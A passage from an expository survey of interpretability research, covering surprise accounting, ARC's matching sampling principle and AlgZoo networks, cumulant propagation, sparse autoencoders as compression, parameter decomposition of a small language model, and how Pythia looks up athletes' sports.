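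One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should treat each as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an average of 4.5 per digit and an estimate of 90 for the sum. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5 and leave the other 19 digits at 4.5 each. A proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all 20 digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

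An estimator's output should also be consistent with proofs, so a proof that Y is at least zero should rule out a negative estimate. The estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, because it could correct any predictable error in advance. Christiano and colleagues tried to formalise this second requirement by requiring errors to average out over a stated range of expressions, but concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. No general-purpose estimator exists yet.

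ARC has tried the idea on the small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. Its heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds, but they come without a guarantee and could be too high.

### Lookup tables and short descriptions

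Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has lower total surprise. ARC's example is a network that has memorised facts. An explanation that uses the way the network generalises may have lower total surprise than a table of those facts.

For Hilton's circuit, a table of the outputs would only move the 256 bits from one column to the other, and the mirror pattern does better than the table by a factor of eleven. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are meant to look random, we would not expect to find a better explanation than the table.

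Surprise accounting resembles the two-part code used in minimum description length, since both add the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to specify what it leaves unexplained. But minimum description length selects a hypothesis for a set of data, which here would be 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. The best hypothesis is a program that ignores its input and prints TRUE. This program describes the outputs perfectly, but it would fit every other circuit that always outputs TRUE equally well, so it cannot explain why this one does. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and requires an explanation to derive the outputs from its gates.

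The circuit in the worked example has only 256 possible inputs, so anyone can try them all and confirm that the output is always TRUE. For a large network, researchers usually have only a sample of its behaviour and want to know about the rest. They could look for the best explanation of a claim that the sample supports, such as "the output is TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs", and then see what else that explanation implies. For the circuit, the mirror pattern is probably still the best explanation of this weaker claim, and it implies that the output is TRUE on every input.

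### The choice of reference class

The bit counts depend on the population of circuits we imagine Hilton's circuit was drawn from. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit because the calculation treats AND and OR as equally likely for every gate. ARC calls this population a reference class and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose XOR gates were as likely as AND and OR gates. Noticing the final OR would take log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. Two random gates would be an AND and an OR only two times in nine, so each of the seven pairs would take 2.17 bits. The mirror-pattern explanation would then take about 31.8 bits instead of 23 for the same circuit. At the other extreme, we could choose a reference class in which every circuit consists of a random half, its negation and an OR gate. The behaviour would then have no surprise.

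Description length has the same problem because it depends on the choice of code. We can still compare two explanations of one circuit if we fix the reference class, but the absolute number of bits means little. ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use subjective ones that match no exact probability distribution, but it has not solved the underlying problem.

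### Doing at least as well as sampling

ARC now mostly uses a more practical test. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of its loss, or for simplicity its accuracy, derived from the weights. It compares this estimate with the one random sampling would give for the same amount of computation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why understanding a network might work better than sampling its outputs. Suppose the output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about three million samples in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. The estimate relies on independence, and if the three conditions always occurred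 together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that understanding never has to do worse than sampling. If we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that takes no longer and satisfies

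(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

provided it receives a suitable explanation, whose length may grow only in proportion to the number of weights. An explanation could meet this condition by simply stating the average, so ARC's full version requires accurate answers on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The length limit also excludes most lookup tables, because each extra input to a circuit like Hilton's adds a few gates but doubles the size of the table.

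The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", because sampling would otherwise pass the test. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a researcher there gives the usual rule that the estimator must never assume unseen behaviour is like the behaviour it has seen. Suppose we expect a network's average output to be 0, run it on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the 100 cases it has checked, so it would estimate 100/2ⁿ until someone gave a reason why the other outputs should also be 1. In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't fully serve as one while "mechanistic" remains undefined.

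Some facts have no structural reason, and the principle allows for them. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 inputs in which only the first ten matter and which happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but the estimator then has to find the 49 per cent by trying the combinations.

For ARC, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. This deliberately departs from most interpretability research and from Lillicrap and Kording's view that understanding requires compactness.

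The conjecture is based on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that any behaviour a heuristic estimate makes extremely unlikely has a structural reason. Hilton's circuit fits this principle, because its 256 TRUEs looked like an impossible coincidence until we noticed the mirror pattern. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose studying a formal version in wide networks with random weights. They prove that such networks have nearly independent outputs if the function applied at each neuron is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The usual ReLU meets this condition only if it is shifted. Near-independence provides a clear baseline for what to expect by chance, so any striking pattern would stand out.

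### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

AlgZoo is a collection of networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The family ARC has studied most finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 weights and must find the smaller of two numbers. It gives each position a score and picks the position with the higher score. The difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048,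 so the network errs only when the numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also counted the surprise in bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions accounts for 4, and finding them nearly equal in two regions accounts for about 22. ARC's criterion for a full understanding is that the total matches the amount of optimisation that training applied. The total of 40 bits plausibly does, but this is an informed judgement because nobody has measured that amount.

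Checking every region works only because there are so few. Their number grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise would soon exceed the size of the weights. For a network with 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5 per cent, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it more or less fully understands the network.

This approach has failed on a network with 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three combine these to track maximums that leave out certain numbers. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 per cent accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to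 those in the handmade one. Most of the remaining 11 neurons also have dense connections, and ARC could not control the errors in its approximations.

By the standards of much interpretability research, this would be a respectable partial explanation. ARC considers it incomplete because it does not yield a good enough estimate of the accuracy, and has issued a public challenge to match sampling on this network. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, even though the network is thousands of times smaller than an early language model.

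### Wide networks with random weights

The test has been easier to pass for problems without learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several such problems. These include estimating how often a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set, and how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

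The strongest result so far concerns layered networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

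In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many weakly related activations, so its input is approximately normally distributed. The method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K, and takes the answer from the last layer's cumulants. For a network n neurons wide, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

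Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

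The method also works well for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

Cumulant propagation estimates a random network's average output from its weights and does better than sampling, so its estimates explain that average in ARC's sense. But the network has no learned algorithm to discover, and the method does not assign a role to any neuron, although a mechanistic explanation is usually meant to tell us what the parts do.

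Trained networks are much harder than random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, while the algorithm keeps only the low-order ones. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice after every training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It has also started a contest with AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. But the ARC researcher who described the rule against extrapolating from samples says that ARC does not yet fully understand how to identify structure and use it in an estimate for even one non-trivial problem.

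## Language models broken into parts with short descriptions

People who study language models usually want to know what the parts do, which they can't learn from cumulant propagation, so they break a model into parts they can examine one at a time. They can do this in many ways, and one way to choose is to prefer the parts that make the description shortest. Researchers have applied this idea to descriptions of a model's activations, its weights, and its whole computation.

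### A dictionary of features

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, although neurons are the obvious parts to break a model into. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model can represent more features (properties of the text, such as being in French) than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few features are present at a time.

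Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover these features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores a vector for each feature, multiplies each vector by its feature's value, and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and label the feature.

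Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. To send someone the activations for a long text, we could send the decoder once and then, for each token (a word or part of a word), only the active features and their values. If L₀ features out of D are active and each value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

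The log₂ D bits identify the feature each value belongs to. The table shows the formula's results for one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each value.

| Representation | Active values | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

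Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where the formula adds 7. The autoencoder's description is the shortest with either figure, though it has a small unfair advantage because the autoencoder reproduces only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The last row is a lookup table, which does as well as it does only because the formula leaves out the dictionary. That omission is reasonable for 25,000 features, because a dictionary of fixed size becomes negligible when spread over enough text, but not for a table that needs a new row for every token. For a billion tokens, the formula would count only 37 bits per token for such a table. Each row would also have to store 768 activations, which takes 5,376 bits, so the total would be more bits than sending the activations directly.

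### Why sparsity favours larger dictionaries

Researchers often use sparsity, meaning a low L₀ for a given reconstruction error, as a stand-in for how easy an autoencoder is to understand. This measure doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can hold more specialised features, so fewer have to be active at once, and sparsity keeps improving until every activation has its own feature and L₀ is 1.

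The same thing happens on a small scale when a feature splits. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on a tenth of tokens, independently. An autoencoder could store A and B, or three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. The average number of active features per token is 0.20 with two features and 0.19 with three, so optimising for sparsity always favours the split.

Splitting features into finer ones can lengthen or shorten the description. The ideal code for a feature that is active with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per token on average. If features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, storing them separately takes 0.938 bits per token. If they occur together on 1 per cent of tokens, splitting them into "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" takes 0.954 bits, which is slightly longer. If they occur together on 8 per cent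 of tokens, the split takes only 0.685 bits, because the combination is common enough to justify its own entry.

Sparsity and description length can also favor different features when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose half the pictures in a set show animals and a quarter show birds. Using one feature for birds and another for other animals takes 1.62 bits per picture. Sending whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits, but this is less sparse because both features are active for every bird.

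Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on handwritten digits by training autoencoders of many sizes to the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits from the data, while the narrowest ones learned dots and small fragments. The features with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits. Most people would choose the strokes too, although this is one simple dataset and the judgement was by eye.

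They require an explanation to have "independent additivity" as well as being short. This means that we can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, and that an explanation of several features is just the separate explanations put together. With 25,000 features there are more than 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. The requirement rules out decoders that combine features in non-linear ways, even if those decoders would compress better.

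However, the features are additive only in reconstructing the activations. The next layer is non-linear, so two features together may have an effect that neither has alone. A dictionary of features is a short description of what a layer produces, but it doesn't explain how the weights produced it.

### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decompose a network's weights directly. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for components, each a vector of the same length, that add up to it. Their example is a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might be scattered over several layers, but together they form a single component. Removing that component should change the output on inputs where the model uses the fact, and on no others.

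Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, has three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. This is a stricter requirement than behavioural faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

2. The minimality loss applies to each input separately. The method estimates how much every component matters, runs the network with only the top few, and penalises any difference from the original output.

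3. The simplicity loss penalises active components that use many layers or many independent patterns within a layer. It adds up |λ|ᵖ over the strengths λ of the patterns in each weight matrix, with p between 0 and 1.

One small test network compresses a list of inputs into a narrower layer and then reconstructs the list. If five inputs have to pass through two neurons, the inputs cannot each have their own neuron. The method still found one component for each input. It also recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons and in another that spreads its functions over several layers.

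The method uses a lot of computing resources because every component is as large as the whole network. It also only approximates each component's importance, since measuring importance exactly would require running the network with every combination of components removed.

Stochastic parameter decomposition followed later in 2025 with two changes. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which adds an output pattern in proportion to how strongly its input pattern is present. It also trains a second network to predict which subcomponents matter on each input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Researchers used it mainly on toy models.

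### What counts as a causally important part

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. The second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. If g is 1, the subcomponent must stay fully switched on. If g is 0, we should be able to remove any fraction of it without changing the model's output. In general, the test multiplies the subcomponent by

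m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every combination of values of r across all the subcomponents.

Testing all combinations matters when subcomponents cancel out. If one adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

The same rule excludes a decomposition that is really a lookup table. Suppose a network has a single weight of 6, so it multiplies its input by 6, and its training inputs are 1 and 2. Someone splits the weight into a component of 6 for the input 1, another 6 for the input 2, and a leftover −6 that is never important. The three add up to 6, as they should, and each training input's component gives the right answer on its own. But on the input 1, the second component is supposed to be unimportant, so the test may leave half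 of it switched on. The weight is then 6 + 3 = 9, and the output is 9 instead of 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could build such a table for any network without looking inside it, by inventing one component for each training example. A lookup table passes intervention tests on whole layers but fails this test, because this test requires that the table's rows not affect each other's answers.

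Nobody can test every combination, so the method samples them. Random samples were too weak a test for language models, because in decompositions trained on them alone, a deliberate search could find removals of supposedly unimportant parts that made the model worse than random guessing. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against an adversary that looks for the most damaging removals. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

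| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging removals the adversary finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random removals |
| Importance minimality | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

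During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the third loss closer to a simple count of the important subcomponents. The fourth loss discourages a single subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes, for example one when its input pattern is positive and another when it is negative. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens, this loss is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent used on 1,000 tokens scores about 9,970, while two used on 500 each score about 8,970 in total, so splitting it lowers the loss. This loss is justified by description length, because errors in a frequently used part add up over more tokens and we would have to write down its weights more precisely.

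### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of English text. They decomposed its 24 attention and middle-layer matrices but not the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and the method used 9,972. On average, 205 of these are important for any one token. Listing those 205 would take about 2,700 bits, and together they contain fewer than 800,000 numbers.

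The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of the subcomponents are switched on. A lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
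| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The gap between a loss of 2.94 and one of 2.71 is significant because the model had already reached 2.94 in the first eighth of its training. The important subcomponents therefore leave out much of what it learned later. The model also does better with random amounts of the "unimportant" subcomponents than with none of them. Either they still contribute something, or the decomposition has adapted to having them, since its training never rewards it for running without them.

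The adversary exposes a bigger weakness, which is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the model's predictions had moved from the original by 0.83, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of such differences. The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues want decompositions to be more robust to having parts removed, but not completely robust. A network in superposition contains many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the circuits whose noise is negative, which would ruin the output of even a good decomposition. Compact proofs run into a similar problem when they must assume that small errors all point the same way. To make this attack harder, the evaluation requires the adversary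 to choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, and they suggest settling it by asking which removals people will want to make.

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using sparse features. Transcoders trained in the usual way increased the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts. When the researchers trained them on the model's final output instead, the best ones increased the loss by 0.23 in the setting they had been trained for, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when the researchers changed how the test passed errors from one layer to the next, the transcoders' loss increase rose to around 3, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors, which the original layers do not do.

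VPD also avoids feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The parts are often easy to describe. In the second layer, one responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases like "it is". Two others make the model attend to recent words. They are spread over several attention heads, so treating each head as a separate part would have split this mechanism up. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other parts of the same kind had very little effect. In another experiment, the researchers changed which emoticons the model predicts by rewriting one vector in a single part.

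The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, but no loss includes its size. Leaving the size out is defensible if the network is only a tool for finding the parts, because anyone can check its predictions by removing parts and running the model. But a reader who wants to know which parts the model will use on a new text has to run the larger network or do a lot of testing.

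### Short weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and they call a short description of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for it. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they don't claim their losses are the best choice.

A short, correct list of subcomponents can leave out how they interact. Suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two subcomponents each contribute 0.6 to that input. Either alone produces no output, but together they produce 0.2, so the neuron acts as a kind of AND gate. A list of the two subcomponents would omit this. With 205 active subcomponents and thousands of neurons, most of the explanation could lie in such interactions. An early look suggested that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but there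 is little evidence for this.

Subcomponents also have to be grouped before they can describe a mechanism that runs through several matrices. The researchers choose the groups by minimising

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is its size. The two terms represent two readers. One already has the full dictionary and needs only the names of the active groups, at log₂ k bits each. The other wants to understand a single input and has to read the weights of every active group. The number α sets how much the second reader counts. The researchers did not tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually clear enough.

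### A description of the whole computation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a general measure for descriptions of a computation. They represent a model as a wiring diagram, together with the function that each box in the diagram computes. An interpretation gives each box an explanation that people can understand. The explanation has to agree with what we would say about the box from watching its behaviour, so a box's position alone doesn't justify labelling it a "colour detector".

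Their starting point is the two-part code:

L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function | explanation)

The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures faithfulness by the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. Because researchers can inspect the whole model, Gauderis and colleagues fix how much error they will accept and look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than minimising the sum of the two terms. The limit applies to each box separately. The description "It computes some mathematical function" is true of every box but fails because nobody could reconstruct the box from it.

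Complexity depends on the reader, which makes it hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues therefore use an upper limit with two parts:

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

The representation complexity, L_rep, measures how much description is needed to specify the wiring and the function of each box. The interpretation complexity, L_int, measures how much more is needed to relate those functions to concepts the reader already has. Their sum is only an upper limit on the complexity of explaining the model, because there may be a shorter explanation than listing its parts and translating their functions into familiar concepts.

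Rewiring a model into simpler boxes without changing what it computes lowers L_rep but may raise L_int. The parsimony criterion is to accept the new version only if

decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int

### A classifier for animals and colours

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate L_rep with a linear model that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. The inputs arrive on three wires carrying 8, 24 and 32 features. The code assigns 8 bits to each weight and 16 bits to each box or wire.

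The crudest description consists of one box with one input wire and one output wire. The box has 4 × 64 = 256 weights, and the description takes 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 bits.

A more detailed description has three boxes. The first condenses the 8 and 24 features into four numbers. An animal box reads those four numbers, and a colour box reads both them and the other 32 features. The description has 208 weights and a total of ten boxes and wires, which together take 1,824 bits.

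The colour box doesn't need the four numbers. If its eight weights for them are zero, we can delete those weights and the wire without changing any output. This saves 80 bits, for a new total of 1,744. It also separates the two tasks, so it should be no harder to relate the boxes to "animal" and "colour", and the change meets the parsimony criterion.

Because the model is linear, we can go further than the published example and multiply the first box and the animal box into one box with 2 × 32 weights. That leaves two separate boxes, seven boxes and wires in total, and 1,136 bits.

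The last step shortens the description the most, but it removes four intermediate numbers that the network computes. This suits a reader who wants only the function, but not one who wants the network's own steps, because an intervention on those numbers no longer corresponds to anything in the description. Explanatory faithfulness has to be a separate requirement, or the shortest description may replace the network's mechanism with a simpler one.

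Methods for real networks involve the same choice. Gauderis and colleagues rank them by how closely the new parts must match the original ones. A transcoder has to match each layer, so it can't represent a mechanism that spans several layers. Some newer methods have to match only the final output. They can find more natural parts, but it is harder to tell which piece of the original network each part describes.

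### Changing the code

The ranking of the classifier's descriptions depends on how we encode the weights. Half of the 256 weights in the single box are zero, because the animal scores don't depend on the colour features and vice versa. Suppose the code uses one bit to mark whether each weight is zero and 8 more bits for each nonzero weight. The crude single-box description now takes 1,328 bits, much less than the 1,944 bits for the refined three-box version with the wire removed. The two separate boxes are still narrowly the shortest description, at 1,264 bits.

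Surprise accounting has the same difficulty with its reference class. One reply is that a sensible conclusion should hold when the code changes, as the preference for two separate boxes does here. Another, which Gauderis and colleagues recommend, is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse connections or hierarchies. If shorter descriptions in that code are always at least as easy to interpret, then every change that shortens the description satisfies the parsimony criterion.

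That result is correct, but it depends almost entirely on its condition. To choose such a code, we would already have to know which descriptions people find easier, and Gauderis and colleagues do not measure this.

An explanation can be simple in ways other than taking few bits to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony, the number of entities in an explanation, from description length and Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. In the original code, for example, the single-box classifier has the fewest parts but the longest description.

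### Whether compression leads to understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), hold that compression and comprehension are closely linked, which gives a reason to expect short descriptions to be understandable. They also hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, as the rule for addition modulo 113 does.

But a short description of a network can be as unreadable as a zip archive. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of replacing parts that have a simple linear relationship to human concepts with fewer parts that don't. This lowers L_rep but makes the description harder to understand.

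The proposals in this area restrict the form of the description. Independent additivity forbids features that make sense only in combination. VPD allows only subcomponents with one input pattern and one output pattern. These rules exclude a zip file as a description, but they don't guarantee that a person will recognise the parts they allow.

Researchers who try to break language models into parts with short descriptions rely on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system with a suitable kind of knowledge. The reasoning is that a capable network succeeds by exploiting real regularities in the world, and people's concepts describe many of the same regularities. If we compress the network while keeping what matters for its performance, we should be left with things we can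 recognise.

There is some evidence for this. The shortest description of handwritten digits used pen strokes, and the modulo-113 network used trigonometry mathematicians already knew. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues gave another language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored very small importances. But the test shows only that the texts have something in common, and a reader could pick out the odd text every time without knowing what the subcomponent contributes to the computation.

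The conjecture conflicts with Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that a network trained on a complicated part of the world has any compact summary. A second compositional argument seems to answer that doubt. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps, each depending on only a few variables, so such a function always has a wiring diagram of reasonable size. But a manageable number of small parts is not enough for understanding. The theorem applies equally to a cryptographic hash function, and the 3,510 transistors of the 6502 already form such a diagram.

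Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. If the code favours what people find easy and no rewiring shortens the description, they take this as a sign that the model has no simpler interpretation. They concede that their measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and mention epiplexity as a possible replacement.

A failed search is weak evidence, though, because the search may have been poor or the code badly chosen. For example, nobody yet knows whether the 11 neurons that ARC could not explain in its 432-weight network have a short description that ARC missed. The conjecture's wording makes it even harder to test, because its defenders can always say that any unexplained behaviour was not "important".

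## Networks that memorise

Some systems work partly like a lookup table. No rule connects the name "Tim Duncan" with basketball, so a language model that can name his sport must have stored the fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls such facts. The model can correctly complete sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

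### Where a language model looks up a sport

Researchers at Google DeepMind traced the lookup of an athlete's sport to five layers near the start of the model, with about 50,000 neurons in total. For a two-part name, the input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A weighted sum of the output activations gives the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, this extracted part of the model was right 86 per cent of the time.

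Adding the two vectors creates a difficulty. Any score that is a weighted sum of the input has to satisfy

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the score is high for both basketball players, it must also be high for at least one of the made-up names. The layers therefore need a non-linear step that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together.

Google DeepMind's tests contradicted the simplest hypothesis, that single neurons do this in one step. Such a neuron might compute ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), which is active only when both names are present. But cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, so later layers must use the results of earlier ones. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly different from those that mattered for eight other facts about him. And in the neurons that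 affect the answer directly, typically only about 23 per cent of the response to the combination of names came from the neuron's own non-linear step, with the rest coming from earlier layers.

A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and the later layers use the code to look up the sport. If so, a probe should fail to read the sport from the early layers, then abruptly succeed at a later one. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers. A weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names but also store some facts, fits the evidence, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

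The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89 per cent of the time. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to the word "External" in "External links", and they could not break the rest of the lookup into steps.

### Whether memorisation has steps to explain

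Google DeepMind's researchers then argued that there may be no such steps to find. In a pure memorisation task, the examples someone has seen are no help with new ones, apart from showing which answers are common. No general property of the input predicts the answer, so a neuron has nothing meaningful to represent on the way to it. We can always describe a neuron by its output for each athlete, for example

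3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

Each neuron in the network can be described by a lookup table that lists its output for every input, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described this way. In a network that recognises images, however, a neuron's table may have a better summary, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left". Some researchers contend that a network that only memorises has no better summary, so the complete table is the only explanation.

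The table is hard to improve on as a summary of the answers. Listing one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes in a fixed order takes at most 1,500 × log₂ 3 bits, or about 2,400 bits. ARC would accept such a table as long as no other explanation had lower total surprise. But the table does not explain how five layers of neurons find the right entry.

The argument also proves less than it seems to, because a system can retrieve arbitrary facts by a method that isn't arbitrary. For example, a program can find a name in an alphabetical list by checking whether it comes before or after the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. Whether a name falls in the first half of the alphabet has nothing to do with whether the person plays baseball, but the program uses this property, and we can explain every step of the search. The team allows for something like this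 when it suggests looking for structure in how a network organises its lookups, perhaps as many weak guesses added together, but it knows of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.

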